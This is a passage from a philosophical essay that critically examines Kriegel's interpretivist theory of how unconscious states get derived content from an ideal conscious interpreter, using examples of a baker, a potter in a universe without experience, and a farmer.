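A baker has bought six months' flour instead of her usual one, and has asked her landlord to fix the rent for three years. Right now she is icing a cake and thinking only about the cake. An ideal interpreter considers her and thinks, "This creature believes that inflation is rising." On Kriegel's account, her belief has its content because such an interpreter is disposed to think this. But the interpreter's thought has fairly complex content too. It is about a particular creature, a belief, and inflation rising, which is different from prices rising, since prices also rise when inflation is steady. If the thought got this content from states like the baker's belief, the account would be circular.

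### Where the regress stops

Suppose all content came from interpretation. The baker's belief would be about inflation because an interpreter, A, took it to be. A's thought would be about the baker's belief because of a second interpreter, B, whose thought would need a third, and so on. No thought in the series would have content of its own from which the others could derive theirs. Having A and B interpret each other doesn't help. Each would have content if the other did, but that is consistent with neither having any.

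Dennett accepts that all intentionality is derived, and looks for a harmless way to end the regress. As Vitasovic describes his solution, we divide an intelligent system into subsystems that are slightly less intelligent, and so have slightly less intentionality. We then divide those, and so on until we reach individual neurons, so the regress is finite and nothing in it has intentionality of its own. A's ability to interpret the baker would then consist in the work of many parts that store, sort and compare, none of which thinks about inflation.

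A follower of Dennett might compare this with descent. Every mammal has a mammal for a mother, yet there have not been infinitely many mammals, because their ancestors become less mammal-like the further back we go. Perhaps content also fades gradually. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks there must be a sharp line between things with content and things without it. But a cat has fur in its own right, whatever its mother's was like, whereas A's thought is supposed to have only the content that some other thought gives it.

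Dividing A into simpler parts shows how something could do an interpreter's work without a smaller interpreter inside it, but not why the result is a thought about inflation. Dennett's answer is again that treating A as having that thought is a reliable way to predict what A will do. This is enough for him because he thinks being a believer is nothing more than being predictable in this way, and the baker is predictable whether or not anyone is thinking about her. Kriegel cannot give the same answer if the baker's belief gets its content from an ascription, because the ascription must then have content itself.

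Kriegel stops the regress at conscious thought, whose content comes from its felt character. He has reasons to believe in such states besides the need to stop somewhere, so the stopping place isn't arbitrary, though Vitasovic makes it sound that way by describing him as positing a class of "privileged" states to avoid the regress. One reason is Charles Siewert's argument that if someone has an experience with a squarish character and nothing nearby is square, the experience is inaccurate whether or not anyone interprets it. Kriegel also imagines a disembodied soul in an otherwise empty world, whose experiences feel exactly like a human being's. It seems that some of the soul's states would be about the same things as ours, although nobody else exists to interpret them.

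Brie Gertler objects to Siewert that an experience's intentional features may automatically produce its felt character, rather than the reverse. Even if the two arguments succeed, they are most convincing for experiences such as seeing a square. It is much less clear that the soul could think about inflation just because of how its experience felt. So the account can safely stop at the interpreter's thought only if that thought can be about inflation because of its felt character, and only if the interpreter can arrive at it without already knowing what any of the baker's standing states are about.

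### Working out beliefs and desires together

As with the zookeeper's bananas, what the baker's purchase shows about her beliefs depends on what she wants. Her standing desires have derived content too, so the interpreter does not know them in advance. An interpreter that interpreted her states one at a time would have to assume one of the facts the account is meant to explain before it could begin.

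The interpreter can consider all of the baker's standing states together. If *x* + *y* = 10 and *x* − *y* = 2, you can't work out *x* from the first equation without knowing *y*, or *y* without knowing *x*. But the two equations together settle that *x* is 6 and *y* is 4, and solving them doesn't require assuming either value. In the same way, the interpreter can consider complete assignments, each giving a content to every one of the baker's standing states. On one assignment, she expects flour to become more expensive and wants to save money. On another, she expects it to become cheaper and wants to ruin her business. Both fit the purchase, just as many pairs of numbers add up to 10, but only the first fits the relief she consciously felt when the price of flour went up the day after her order.

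The interpreter can try out an assignment of contents as a hypothesis without knowing that it is true, so ascribing the whole set at once does not presuppose any member of it. There might still be a circle if the baker's belief gets its content from her desire and the desire gets its content from the belief. In his overview, Kriegel describes a 2010 argument by Bourget on which something like this happens. States without experience have their contents first of all as a network, and each derives its content partly from others. An interpretivist can avoid the circle by saying that the belief and the desire both get their contents from the interpreter's conscious thinking. They then depend on each other only in that the interpreter would not ascribe one without the other.

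The set has to include more than the baker's beliefs and desires, however. Inflation requires prices, and prices require money. A printed note is probably money because people are willing to accept it, expect others to accept it and understand the figure on it. Their standing attitudes have derived content, and so does the figure. Before it has interpreted anyone, then, the interpreter does not know that inflation is rising, or even that money exists. It knows only which people hand which slips of paper to which others. Yet the principle of charity requires it to presume that the baker is mostly right, and it cannot compare her beliefs about inflation with the facts until it knows the facts. It therefore has to interpret her customers, her bank and the labels on her shelves along with her. This adds many unknowns but also much evidence, so it introduces no new kind of circularity, though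 it makes the content of her belief depend on the best interpretation of a whole society.

The interpreter's own knowledge is more of a problem. It knows every fact except those about derived content, but no ordinary mind thinks consciously of everything it knows. While the interpreter considers the baker, its knowledge of last year's wheat harvest would normally be a standing state, and on Kriegel's account standing states have only derived content. The interpreter would then be ideal partly because it had states with derived content. Those states would need another ideal interpreter, which would have standing knowledge of its own, and the regress would start again.

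Kriegel might reply that these background states need no content. His summary of his view, quoted in Pitt's *The Quality of Thought* (2024), requires only that the baker's belief be such as to elicit a certain conscious thought in the interpreter. Whatever happens in between could be purely physical. But the interpreter must also be *ideal*, and we need a way to say which physical processes would make it so. We cannot define them as the ones that lead to correct ascriptions, because on this account an ascription is correct only if an ideal interpreter would make it. It seems safer to suppose that the interpreter is conscious of everything it knows, all at once. None of its knowledge would then have derived content, but its mind would be very unlike a human one.

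### Whether a thought about inflation has a feel of its own

Someone who thinks that inflation is rising and someone who thinks only that prices are rising may picture the same supermarket shelf and feel the same slight worry. As with the thought about bananas, neither images nor inner words can distinguish the two thoughts, so the interpreter's thought about inflation needs a felt character of its own.

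Loar, Bourget and Mendelovici have argued that the felt character of thought is too thin to account for everything people ordinarily take themselves to be thinking about. Bourget and Mendelovici's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives democracy and the square root function as difficult cases. All three agree with Kriegel that intentionality begins in experience, so he cannot dismiss their objection as hostility to the whole approach.

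Bourget thinks that using concepts such as *circle*, *wrong*, *animal*, *person*, *meaning* and *causation* has a characteristic feel that is not just imagery, at least for someone who makes an effort to grasp them. His doubts are about more abstract or complicated matters. The concepts of a person and of meaning would take an interpreter some way towards the thought that a creature believes something, but the concept of *inflation* is a harder case.

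Perhaps the interpreter could think of inflation in simpler terms: people exchange objects for tokens, and the number of tokens they ask for most objects is growing faster than before. An ideal interpreter could hold all of this in mind at once, but might then ascribe a belief the baker does not have. The baker may never have thought of inflation in this way, and a belief about inflation is not obviously the same as a belief about tokens, even if the two can't differ in truth. Bourget accepts that what people consciously grasp only roughly matches the meanings of their words, and suggests that this explains some apparently irrational behaviour. A rough match matters much more in an ideal interpreter than in an ordinary thinker, because whatever is missing from the interpreter's thought will also be missing from the baker's belief.

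Adam Pautz's objection is more general. *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?* separates the claim that cognitive phenomenology exists from the claim that it determines content. The second claim is that, for at least some felt characters of thought, anyone who has a thought with that character must thereby have a belief or desire with one particular content. Pautz argues that this claim is false even if cognitive phenomenology exists. He also complains that its supporters do little more than assert it, and quotes Strawson, who asks how cognitive experience can deliver a determinate content and answers, "It just can." Interpretivism requires the even stronger claim that, for *every* content that a state without experience has, there is a possible conscious thought that ascribes that content and gets its own content from how it feels.

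Kriegel supports cognitive phenomenology by adapting Strawson's example of the French news. He imagines a string of sounds that is a report of a distant war in one language and a bedtime story in another. Speakers of the two languages would have different experiences on hearing it. Horgan and Tienson use the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring", which can be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to visit. They think the experience of reading it changes with the interpretation, even when the inner sound stays the same.

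The word "inflation" is a harder test, because some economists once used it to mean growth in the money supply, whereas most people now use it to mean a general rise in prices. Two readers who understand "inflation is rising" in these two ways may both picture banknotes and feel uneasy. Any further difference in what the thought is like for them is subtle, and many people will be unable to say whether they find one. Even a clear difference would show only that the feel of these two thoughts varies with their content. Understanding the sentence might produce the feel, in which case the feel would not be what gives the thought its content.

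Pitt argues for the stronger conclusion from the fact that people can normally tell what they are thinking at once, without inference. He claims that the only plausible explanation is that each thought has its own felt character, which constitutes its content. Joseph Levine replies that a person might come to represent, without inference, that she is thinking what she is thinking. Pitt answers that this explanation works only if thoughts have the felt character in dispute. Levine's proposal at least shows how someone could know her thoughts immediately without their contents coming from their feel, so Pitt has to show that his explanation is better.

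Pautz describes a community exactly like ours physically and in all its sensory experience, but with no cognitive phenomenology. He argues that his opponents must show that its members' thoughts would be much less determinate than ours. Suppose its central bankers publish the same tables as ours and argue about the same interest rates. It is hard to believe they have only a hazy idea of what inflation is. Kriegel could agree, and say that their thoughts have derived content because an ideal interpreter outside the community would ascribe it to them. But that interpreter would itself need cognitive phenomenology, or its thoughts would have no content from which theirs could derive.

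If the interpreter's thought does not get *inflation* from its feel, it might get it from its connections with other mental states, which Loar thinks are the source of much of the content of thought. But then the baker's belief could get *inflation* from similar connections in her own mind, and it is unclear why she would need an interpreter. If the interpreter's thought instead gets *inflation* from a second interpreter, the regress begins again. So Kriegel cannot allow that the interpreter's thoughts have only a thin felt character.

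Kriegel thinks that human thought also has a felt character of its own. He says that "everyday experiential overwhelm" persuades him of this, meaning that his inner life interests him much more than it would if he had only perceptual experiences. According to Kind, he went on to distinguish six irreducible kinds of felt character. Three are not sensory: the cognitive kind, the conative kind (wanting and willing), and the kind that belongs to merely entertaining an idea. But someone's inner life could be very interesting and include all six kinds without a separate feel for every economic variable. Anyone who defends interpretivism in this way has to rest a theory of *unconscious* belief on a claim about conscious thinking that even many sympathetic philosophers find false to their experience.

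Another possible reply is that the interpreter's thoughts may have a much richer feel than human thoughts do. The interpreter may already need to be conscious of everything it knows, so giving it richer thoughts would not add much to what the theory assumes. It is less clear why we should believe that such thoughts are possible. Maher reports that Kriegel's book begins with the thesis that we get our idea of intentionality only from encounters with our own conscious experiences, and that anything else with intentionality must be suitably similar or related to them. If no human has ever had an experience whose feel alone made it about something as abstract as inflation, we know the interpreter's experience only as whatever would fill the role the theory gives it.

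There may be experiences that no human has had. People readily believe that some animals see colours we cannot, because they have seen other colours and can imagine more of the same kind. The step from the look of a square to the feel of a thought about inflation is much larger. It would be smaller if Bourget is right that *meaning* and *causation* have a feel, because some of our abstract thinking would then already work as the interpreter's is supposed to. This reply is therefore more plausible to someone who thinks human cognitive phenomenology is limited than to someone who thinks there is none.

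The words "this creature" cause a separate difficulty. Suppose a distant planet exactly like Earth has a duplicate of the baker, and a duplicate of the interpreter is thinking about her. The two interpreters' thoughts feel the same, but they are about different women. Pautz notes that if felt character is intrinsic to the thinker, it cannot settle contents that differ between such duplicates. But Kriegel's principle requires a thought about the particular state that has the content. Orlando reports that Kriegel denies that the content of an experience is ever singular in this sense, and models it on descriptions instead. The interpreter would then think of the baker as the one who works at a certain place and has a certain history. Orlando finds this proposal underdeveloped. But an interpreter who knows so many facts could probably find a description that fits only one creature, unless the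 universe contains exact repetitions. This problem therefore seems less serious than the one about inflation.

### The higher-order tracking theory

Even if the interpreter's thought has the right felt character, Kriegel still has to explain how that character makes the thought about anything. He develops two explanations in the 2011 book, and Maher describes him as "torn" between them. One is adverbialism, which holds that a thought is directed in a certain way without standing in any relation to what it is about. Kriegel leans slightly towards the other, the *higher-order tracking theory*.

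On an ordinary tracking theory, the experience of seeing a cat is about a cat because it tracks cats. The higher-order theory adds a second mental state, which tracks the experience as tracking a cat. This second state makes the experience about a cat, and the experience's felt character depends on what the second state tracks it as tracking. Maher explains that the view appeals to Kriegel because Kriegel thinks that, on the best theory of consciousness, a state is conscious if a higher-order state represents it in the right way. If representing is tracking, this theory can be combined with the account of representation that Kriegel considers most respectable to a naturalist.

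On this theory, the interpreter's thought about the baker is about her because a higher-order state tracks the thought in a certain way. The higher-order state is presumably unconscious, since a conscious one would need a third state above it, and so on. If it represents the thought, it is an unconscious state with content. But on Kriegel's account, an unconscious state has content only because an ideal interpreter is disposed to ascribe it. That interpreter's conscious thought would need its own higher-order state, and so another interpreter. Interpretivism's explanation of unconscious representation would therefore rely on unconscious representation.

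Maher and Orlando both discuss Kriegel's plan to combine the higher-order theory with interpretivism, but neither raises this problem. Whether Kriegel can avoid it is an open question.

The simplest answer is that the higher-order state tracks the thought without having any content. Tree rings can track the weather without being about it until someone interprets them, and the higher-order state might be no different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this answer some support by allowing that all intentionality could depend on experience even if experience turned out to reduce to tracking. It also notes that nobody can reduce consciousness to intentionality and then reduce intentionality to consciousness, so the tracking must not itself count as intentionality. Kriegel would then have to give up the simple assumption that to represent is to track, at least if representing means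 having a content. Otherwise the early visual state that turns a woman's wrist would represent the mug's handle just by tracking it, without an interpreter.

It is also doubtful that contentless tracking could do what the theory requires. The higher-order state has to track the thought *as* tracking one thing and not another that always accompanies it. Kriegel reports the argument that tracking is too coarse for this, since whatever tracks the evening star also tracks the morning star. According to Orlando, Kriegel replies that the two experiences track different appearances, namely how Venus looks to someone who recognises it as the evening star and how it looks to someone who recognises it as the morning star. This is plausible for things that have a look, but inflation has none. If its "appearance" is only what it is like to think about it, the theory relies on the felt character it was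 supposed to explain.

A different answer is that the higher-order state and the state it represents are the same state. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Subjective Consciousness* describes an earlier theory of Kriegel's on which a conscious state represents itself. The experience of seeing a ripe tomato, for example, has a first-order content about the tomato and a higher-order content about the experience. If the interpreter's thought represented itself, its content would not depend on a further, unconscious state.

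Parts of Kriegel's overview fit this answer better than they fit the theory Maher describes. Kriegel says that an unconscious state of the visual system can represent a circle *to* a neuroscientist, but only because the neuroscientist has a separate representation of that state. A conscious state represents something to its subject without the subject needing a separate representation of the state. But it is hard to see how a thought could *track* itself, since tracking usually involves one thing responding to another. One part of the thought might track another part, but we could then ask whether the tracking part has content by itself and, if so, where that content comes from.

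Adverbialism avoids these questions, because on this view the interpreter's thought is directed in a certain way without a second state to make it so. It also handles beliefs about impossible things better. Suppose the baker's son has seen a picture of an Escher triangle, which people can draw but could never build, and believes he could make one out of wood. To ascribe this belief to him, the interpreter must think of an Escher triangle. Nothing could have that shape, so there is nothing for a thought to track, or for a higher-order state to track a thought as tracking. Orlando disputes this, suggesting that a thinker might be related to a property that nothing has, or that some abstract or imaginary object might have the shape. But it is hard to see how a state could respond to such a property or object the way a visual state responds to a cat.

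If she is wrong, an interpreter whose thoughts worked by higher-order tracking could not ascribe the boy's belief, so on Kriegel's account the boy would not have it. An adverbialist interpreter could ascribe it, but Kriegel thinks adverbialism is incompatible with naturalism, and Orlando complains that it leaves the nature of this directedness obscure.

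## A planet with no interpreter: what the idealization costs

A potter and her neighbour live on a planet in a universe where nothing, including them, ever has an experience. The rest of that universe is rock and gas. Every evening the potter locks her workshop and leaves the key under a flowerpot. One night her neighbour borrows the key and leaves it on a window ledge. In the morning the potter lifts the flowerpot, finds bare ground and starts to search. If she were human, we would say she wrongly believed the key was under the flowerpot.

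The potter only has to behave like a human being, whatever is inside her. She need not be an atom-for-atom copy of one, which many philosophers think would have to be conscious. The planet's inhabitants may also interpret one another. When the neighbour sees the potter walking towards the flowerpot, he may call out that the key is on the ledge. But none of these interpreters is conscious, and on Kriegel's account only a conscious interpretation can end the regress.

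Does the state that sent the potter to the flowerpot have the content that the key is there? Kriegel's writings support both answers.

### Two answers about the same state

Kriegel writes in his overview that if all intentionality derives from phenomenal intentionality, it appears to follow that there would be no intentionality without phenomenal intentionality. No state in the potter's universe ever has felt character, so her state is not about the key or anything else.

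The principle that Pitt quotes from Kriegel's paper on unconscious content implies the opposite, because its ideal interpreter need only be *possible*. A perfectly rational conscious being who considered the potter would note that she put the key under the flowerpot herself, looked there first, and would have gone straight to the ledge if she had watched her neighbour. It would ascribe to her the belief that the key was under the flowerpot. If such a being is possible, her state has that content.

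Four claims cannot all be true: (1) nothing in the potter's universe is conscious; (2) a universe without consciousness contains no content; (3) a state has a content if a possible ideal interpreter would ascribe it; and (4) a possible ideal interpreter would ascribe a content to the potter's state. The first claim is part of the example, so at least one of the others must be false.

Kriegel might deny that the interpreter would ascribe anything. Declan Smithies, whose view Pitt also discusses, holds that a creature incapable of consciousness has no beliefs, because genuine reasoning must be open to conscious reflection. A perfectly rational interpreter who agreed with Smithies would describe only the potter's movements. But Kriegel wants his interpreter to ascribe contents to stages of early vision and to printed sentences, which are not open to conscious reflection either. He would have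 to add to his principle that a state can have derived content only if it belongs to or comes from something conscious.

That leaves the claim about universes without consciousness and the claim about possible interpreters. Kriegel states the first cautiously, in a survey that mostly describes other people's views. But he lists himself there among those who think all intentionality derives from phenomenal intentionality, so he has to address the consequence himself.

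### Requiring an actual conscious being

If a conscious being must actually exist, the potter's state has no content and the remark in the overview is correct. But it is hard to say what this being has to do. It can't be required to interpret the potter, because nobody has ever interpreted most of the zookeeper's beliefs either. If it only has to exist, then all the potter's states would gain contents when a snail a billion light years away first felt warm and lose them when the last such snail died, even though the snail has nothing to do with where the potter looks for her key.

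A better version requires actual beings who can interpret, and treats the ideal interpreter as an improved version of them. This rules out the snail, and it gives actual conscious beings something to contribute, namely the abilities that we then imagine perfected. But it still implies that the potter would gain beliefs when thinkers evolved in some galaxy she could never reach. (A machine without experience on Earth is in a different position, because conscious people built it and use it.)

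Strawson suggested in 2010 that an unconscious state can have a determinate content if conscious thought played a part in the history that produced it. The zookeeper's belief has such a history, since she once watched a monkey take a banana, but the potter's does not. The suggestion at least ties the content to an experience that helped produce the state. Pitt objects that it is hard to see how being caused by a conscious state could give a state content, unless the cause left behind some property that was enough for content by itself, and another state might have that property without the history. Kriegel also has reason to avoid the suggestion, because it would make the interpreter unnecessary in the zookeeper's case and would not help with the woman reaching for a mug, whose early visual state need not come from anything she once consciously thought.

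### Allowing a merely possible one

If the interpreter need only be possible, the potter's state has content for the same reason as the zookeeper's. That is the natural reading of Kriegel's principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes his interpreter as a possible one. This reading also fits the comparison with colour. If a tomato can be red in a dark cellar, a rock can be red in a universe without eyes.

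But then experience no longer brings content into the world. An ideal interpreter is either possible or not, in the broadest sense of "possible", and this does not depend on what a particular universe contains. If one is possible, the requirement that there be a possible interpreter excludes nothing, and a universe without experience meets it as well as one full of experience. Consciousness would still be part of the explanation of what derived content *is*, but it would not have to exist for anything to have derived content.

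This also changes how Kriegel's view compares with Searle's. In the overview, Kriegel ranks his own view, that all intentionality derives from phenomenal intentionality, above Searle's view that it derives from intentionality that is *potentially* phenomenal. But if the interpreter is merely possible, Kriegel's view also relies on potential consciousness. In one way it is less demanding than Searle's, since Searle requires that the state itself could be conscious, while Kriegel would require only that somebody could be conscious of what it represents.

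Kriegel could try to restore the link with actual experience by defining the ideal interpreter as an idealized version of human beings as they actually are. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, describes a similar move in ethics. If a state of affairs is good when an ideally impartial observer would judge it good, this seems to imply that cruelty would have been good if people had been disposed to approve of it. Modeling the observer on people as they actually are avoids this implication, because the moral facts then stay the same even in situations where people would have judged differently. In the same way, the potter's belief would have its content because of how idealized versions of *us* would interpret her. Actual experience would then matter, but it would be experience in our universe, which has no connection with hers.

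Kriegel claims only epistemic necessity for his principle, so he may be able to avoid the question. Each of us can tell that the actual world contains experience, so the potter's universe is not a way the actual world could turn out to be, and the principle may not apply to it. That would remove the contradiction but leave the question about her state unanswered.

### Restricting the thesis to actual states

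The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the strong and moderate theses as claims about actual states only, so the imaginary potter's state cannot be a counterexample to either. The entry compares them to causal theories, some of which allow that there could have been kinds of intentionality that do not depend on the relevant causal relations. This limit is sensible for a theory of actual minds, but such a theory no longer claims to explain what aboutness is in every possible case. The limit also does not protect interpretivism from the potter example, because interpretivism makes a stronger claim than either thesis.

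The restriction is less useful if the potter's planet is in a remote part of our own universe. Her state is then actual, so a defender of the moderate thesis must say either that it has no content or that it owes its content to some experience. An ideal interpreter would have the same evidence as before, all of it about keys, flowerpots and neighbours. If that evidence justifies ascribing a belief to the potter in our universe, it is hard to see why it would not do so in a universe without us.

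The moderate thesis causes another difficulty, which affects even the zookeeper. According to the thesis, her belief has its content at least partly *in virtue of* phenomenal intentional states. But if the interpreter is merely possible, nobody has the relevant thought, so her belief can't have its content in virtue of it. Her belief might have its content in virtue of being disposed to produce such a thought, but a disposition to produce an experience is not an experience. Interpretivism therefore counts as a version of the moderate thesis only if we allow this indirect dependence. Searle's view needs the same allowance, since an unconscious belief may never produce the conscious thought that is supposed to give it its content.

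Allowing a merely possible interpreter seems to be Kriegel's best choice. He would have to give up one cautious remark and the idea that experience has to come first, but requiring an actual conscious being would make the potter's beliefs depend on events that have nothing to do with her.

### Pitt's objections

Pitt thinks that neither the potter nor the zookeeper has standing beliefs with content, and that an interpreter cannot give them any. Pitt first objects that Kriegel's principle assigns too many contents. It requires only *some* possible interpreter under *some* possible conditions, so one state could have many contents, perhaps infinitely many, and some might be inconsistent. An interpreter who saw the potter only when she reached for the window ledge might reasonably conclude that she had always believed the key was there. Pitt infers that either the state's content is an enormous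 disjunction or there is no fact about which interpretation is correct.

Kriegel can deal with this example by requiring that the conditions include full information, since an interpreter who had also seen her lift the flowerpot would not make the mistake. He accepts that there may sometimes be no single best interpretation, but he expects such cases to be "extremely infrequent" (quoted in Vitasovic) and therefore harmless. The example does not settle whether fully informed interpreters could still disagree.

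Pitt's second objection, which he regards as the fundamental one, is that interpreting a state doesn't change its intrinsic nature. Kriegel assumes that felt character constitutes intentionality, and Pitt takes felt character to be an intrinsic feature of a state. Interpreting the potter, however well, doesn't give her state a felt character, so the interpreter only treats the state *as if* it had content. Pitt says that being interpretable as thinking something differs from thinking it as much as being interpretable as in pain differs from being in pain.

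Pitt raises the same problem for Searle, Strawson and others who look for a compromise. They want to say that felt character constitutes intentionality, that felt character requires consciousness, and that unconscious states have intentionality. These three claims are inconsistent. Pitt argues that it doesn't help to call the intentionality of unconscious states "derived". If derived intentionality is real intentionality, felt character must constitute it, and if it isn't, unconscious states have no intentionality.

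Kriegel can answer that he does not hold the first of the three claims in that form. He thinks that felt character constitutes *underived* intentionality and that some states without felt character have the derived kind, and these views are consistent. Many real properties are extrinsic. A woman whose husband dies at sea becomes a widow at once, though nothing changes in her, and she is a real widow, not an as-if one. Vitasovic reports a similar reply, for which she thanks Davide Bordini, that we shouldn't expect derived content to be intrinsic because it comes from elsewhere. She responds that philosophers who insist on the importance of felt character have no good reason to call the derived kind intentionality as well. The dispute looks partly verbal here, since Pitt is willing to say that unconscious states carry information and have "intentionality" in some sense. But he denies that they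 have the definite kind of content that a person can think or judge.

The example of the widow does not help with the potter, however, because a woman is a widow only if she actually had a husband who died. Kriegel needs a property that a thing can have even if nothing ever responds to it, and being poisonous is a better model. Arsenic would be really poisonous, not just as-if poisonous, in a universe where nothing had ever lived, because of what it would do to a living body. The content of the potter's state might likewise be a power to lead an ideal interpreter to a certain thought. Pitt's comparison with pain does not show that derived content could not be such a power, because pain is plainly not a power to make others think that one is in pain.

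Vitasovic also objects that an interpreter's ascription makes no causal difference to the state. The comparison with poison partly answers this. Arsenic's chemistry makes it poisonous and also explains what it does in a test tube. Similarly, the facts that would lead an interpreter to ascribe the belief to the potter also explain why she lifted the flowerpot. But the fact that arsenic is poisonous doesn't explain what happens in the test tube, and the content of the potter's belief likewise seems not to explain what she did. Pitt would welcome this result, since he argues that unconscious states can make sense of what people think and do without having any content, provided that they bring about the transitions that rational thought requires. The comparison therefore supports the claim that derived content is real better than it supports the claim that such content explains behaviour.

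### What an idealized disposition rests on

Whether the disposition belonged to the interpreter or to the belief seemed to matter little in the zookeeper's case, but it matters in the potter's, because her universe contains no interpreter. Kriegel should therefore say, as he does in his paper, that the disposition belongs to her state. A lump of sugar is soluble even where there is no water, because its structure and the laws of nature determine what would happen if there were some.

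The potter's brain, her habits and the history of the key could correspond to the structure of the sugar, but it is harder to find something that corresponds to the laws. In a note to his overview, Kriegel mentions David Chalmers's view that basic laws of nature connect experience with the physical world. If that view is right and the potter is physically just like us, her universe must lack those laws, and perhaps no conscious interpreter could exist there unless the laws were different. So the interpreter has to be possible in a very broad sense. Kriegel refused to use such a broad sense when he reconstructed Searle's argument, because even an amoeba could then be conscious. The broad sense does less harm here, because the interpreter still has to find something in the amoeba worth interpreting.

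Adding the interpreter may also change what it is supposed to interpret. Suppose the potter believes that no stranger has ever entered her valley. If she notices the interpreter walk in, she will stop believing this. Byrne imagines an invisible onlooker with hidden cameras, whom she wouldn't notice, but even an invisible stranger in the valley would make her belief false. Since charity favours interpretations that make the potter right, the interpreter's arrival would count slightly against ascribing a belief that she really has. Similarly, nothing in her universe is conscious, but no conscious interpreter could be there and know this, because its presence would make it false. Philosophers call this kind of problem the conditional fallacy, in which the test for a property changes whether the thing has the property.

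The interpreter could avoid this by staying outside and considering the potter's universe as it is without an interpreter. But Kriegel's principle requires the potter's state to *elicit* a thought in the interpreter, and a state can't cause anything in a universe it isn't part of. Kriegel would have to mean something weaker, perhaps that an ideal interpreter with a complete description of the potter's universe would arrive at the thought. Rationality, rather than a law of nature, would then connect her state with the thought.

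The interpreter must also have knowledge and powers of reasoning that nobody has ever had. Brian Ball defends part of this idealization in *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter*. Some of Davidson's readers think his interpreter should have only the evidence available to ordinary people, because speakers could not communicate if nobody could find out what they meant. Ball replies with the example of creatures that resemble us but see ultraviolet light, as bees do. We should be able to say such creatures have beliefs about ultraviolet colours, though we need optics to find this out. Once we allow optics as evidence, there seems to be no principled limit on what else to allow. This is a good reason not to limit the interpreter's evidence, but it also means we can never consult an ideal interpreter. We can only guess what it would say about the potter by interpreting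 her as well as we can.

Perfect rationality is harder to specify than complete evidence. Byrne warns against defining an ideal judge as one who has whatever it takes to be right, since the facts on any subject would then trivially match the judge's opinion. He describes two interpreters who avoid this problem. The "Homely Interpreter" uses whatever unspoken methods people ordinarily use to work out what others believe, but never loses concentration or misapplies them. Davidson's radical interpreter works more like a scientist in an unknown country. Kriegel's interpreter borrows Dennett's method, so it is closer to the Homely Interpreter.

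An interpreter who follows human methods is not a trivial invention, but it is odd for human methods to settle what the potter believes. Ball discusses Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could speak, we could not understand him. He suggests that this is mainly because lions care about different things, and says that a correct interpretation of a lion must respect the lion's interests, not the interpreter's. The potter might sort clays by a quality that no human has ever had reason to notice. To interpret her correctly, the interpreter has to put aside the habits and interests peculiar to human beings. The interpreter is then left with standards that apply to any rational interpreter, such as preferring hypotheses that explain more and make better sense of what she does. But these standards, together with the facts about the potter, may already pick out one ascription.

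### Whether the interpreter makes the content or finds it

If the standards and the facts pick out one ascription, a simpler theory is available. The potter's state has the content that the key is under the flowerpot because ascribing this content makes the best sense of her. No one has to ascribe it, or even be able to. David Lewis had this kind of theory in mind. Byrne points out that Lewis was asking how the other facts about a person determine what she believes, not how we could discover it. Ball reports that Lewis and Timothy Williamson gave the interpreter no role in their theories.

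Byrne has a test for whether a theory needs its interpreter. Suppose someone proposes, implausibly, that to believe that snow is white is just to be disposed to produce the words "snow is white". We could add an interpreter who knows this rule, observes who is disposed to produce the words and announces who has the belief. But we could remove this interpreter and keep the whole theory. Byrne thinks that Dennett and Davidson need theirs, because neither offers a rule that could replace the interpreter. It is less clear that Kriegel needs his. The standards of good interpretation may be too complicated for anyone to write down, but his theory requires only that they exist.

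Even where a theory needs an interpreter, Byrne doubts that it explains what makes ascriptions true, partly because a biconditional alone doesn't settle this. He adds that interpretivism explains belief in terms of what an interpreter would believe, and so takes facts about content for granted. This second objection is weaker against Kriegel than against Dennett and Davidson, because Kriegel separately explains how conscious thoughts get their content. But he still needs a reason to think that the interpreter's response explains the potter's content and not the reverse.

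The comparison with poison suggests how an interpreter could be essential to what content is, even though its answer is never in doubt. Arsenic, cyanide and snake venom have little in common chemically, and we group them together because of what they do to living things. In the same way, the potter and a human being might both believe that a key is under a flowerpot, even though their brains have nothing relevant in common. The facts about each of them settle what an interpreter would say, but those different facts might count as cases of the same belief only because the interpreter would give the same answer for both.

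But an interpreter, unlike a poisoned body, responds for reasons. An ideal interpreter ascribes the belief to the potter *because* she hid the key there, looked there first and was not present when her neighbour moved it. If we asked it to justify the ascription, it could cite these facts and the standards of good explanation without mentioning itself. So the potter and the human being already have something in common, because the reasons support ascribing the same belief to both, and would do so even if no interpreter were possible. Colour may be different, since a tomato looks red to people without their having any reason to see it as red.

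Ball's positive proposal gives the interpreter a more modest role. He starts from John Hawthorne's observation that anyone interested in whether the key is under the flowerpot is thereby interested in whether it is *true* that the key is there, so every agent has some interest in truth. Ball concludes that it is appropriate for interpreters to describe one another as having states that can be true or false, which they would never do on the basis of physics alone. One objection is that an agent can have an interest in truth without having the concept of truth. Ball replies that interpreters do not need the concept and only need to ascribe contents that are in fact true or false.

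On this view, physics cannot replace interpretation as a *method*, because a physicist who recorded every movement of the potter's hand would have no reason to mention what the potter believed. But the physical facts may still make it true that she believes it. Ball does not claim that an interpreter is a further ingredient of the facts. He aims to clarify theories of interpretation, not to defend them, and he has little sympathy with the phenomenal intentionality programme. Still, Kriegel could accept almost everything Ball says about the interpreter's method, and would then have to explain why that method should do more than find contents that are already there.

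It is even easier to remove consciousness from the account than to remove the interpreter. Ball agrees with Deborah Tollefsen that an interpreter's point of view is a matter of rationality and need not involve consciousness. Suppose the potter's descendants build a perfect reasoner that has no experiences. It applies the same standards to the same facts and prints "She believed that the key was under the flowerpot." Kriegel can reply that the printed words mean nothing unless something conscious could interpret them. But even if he is right, this is a condition on ascribing the belief to the potter, and it is not obvious why it should also be a condition on her having it.

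Experience would matter to the potter's own content only if it supplied something that the facts and the standards leave out. In the zookeeper's case it supplied evidence about what she wanted. There is no such evidence about the potter, so more rival interpretations of her may survive. But that would be a reason to care about the experiences of the creature being interpreted rather than the interpreter's. The interpreter's own thinking could help to make the content only if two interpretations fitted all the facts equally well and the interpreter's choice settled which was correct.

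## Rabbits, umbrellas and rival interpretations

A farmer mending his tractor isn't thinking about rabbits, but he has believed all week that there is a rabbit under his barn. Suppose one ideal interpreter ascribes this belief to him, and another ascribes the belief that there are undetached rabbit parts under his barn, meaning parts such as ears and feet that are still joined to a rabbit. If the facts about the farmer support both ascriptions equally well, only the interpreter's choice could settle what he believes. But these two interpreters choose differently, and neither is mistaken.

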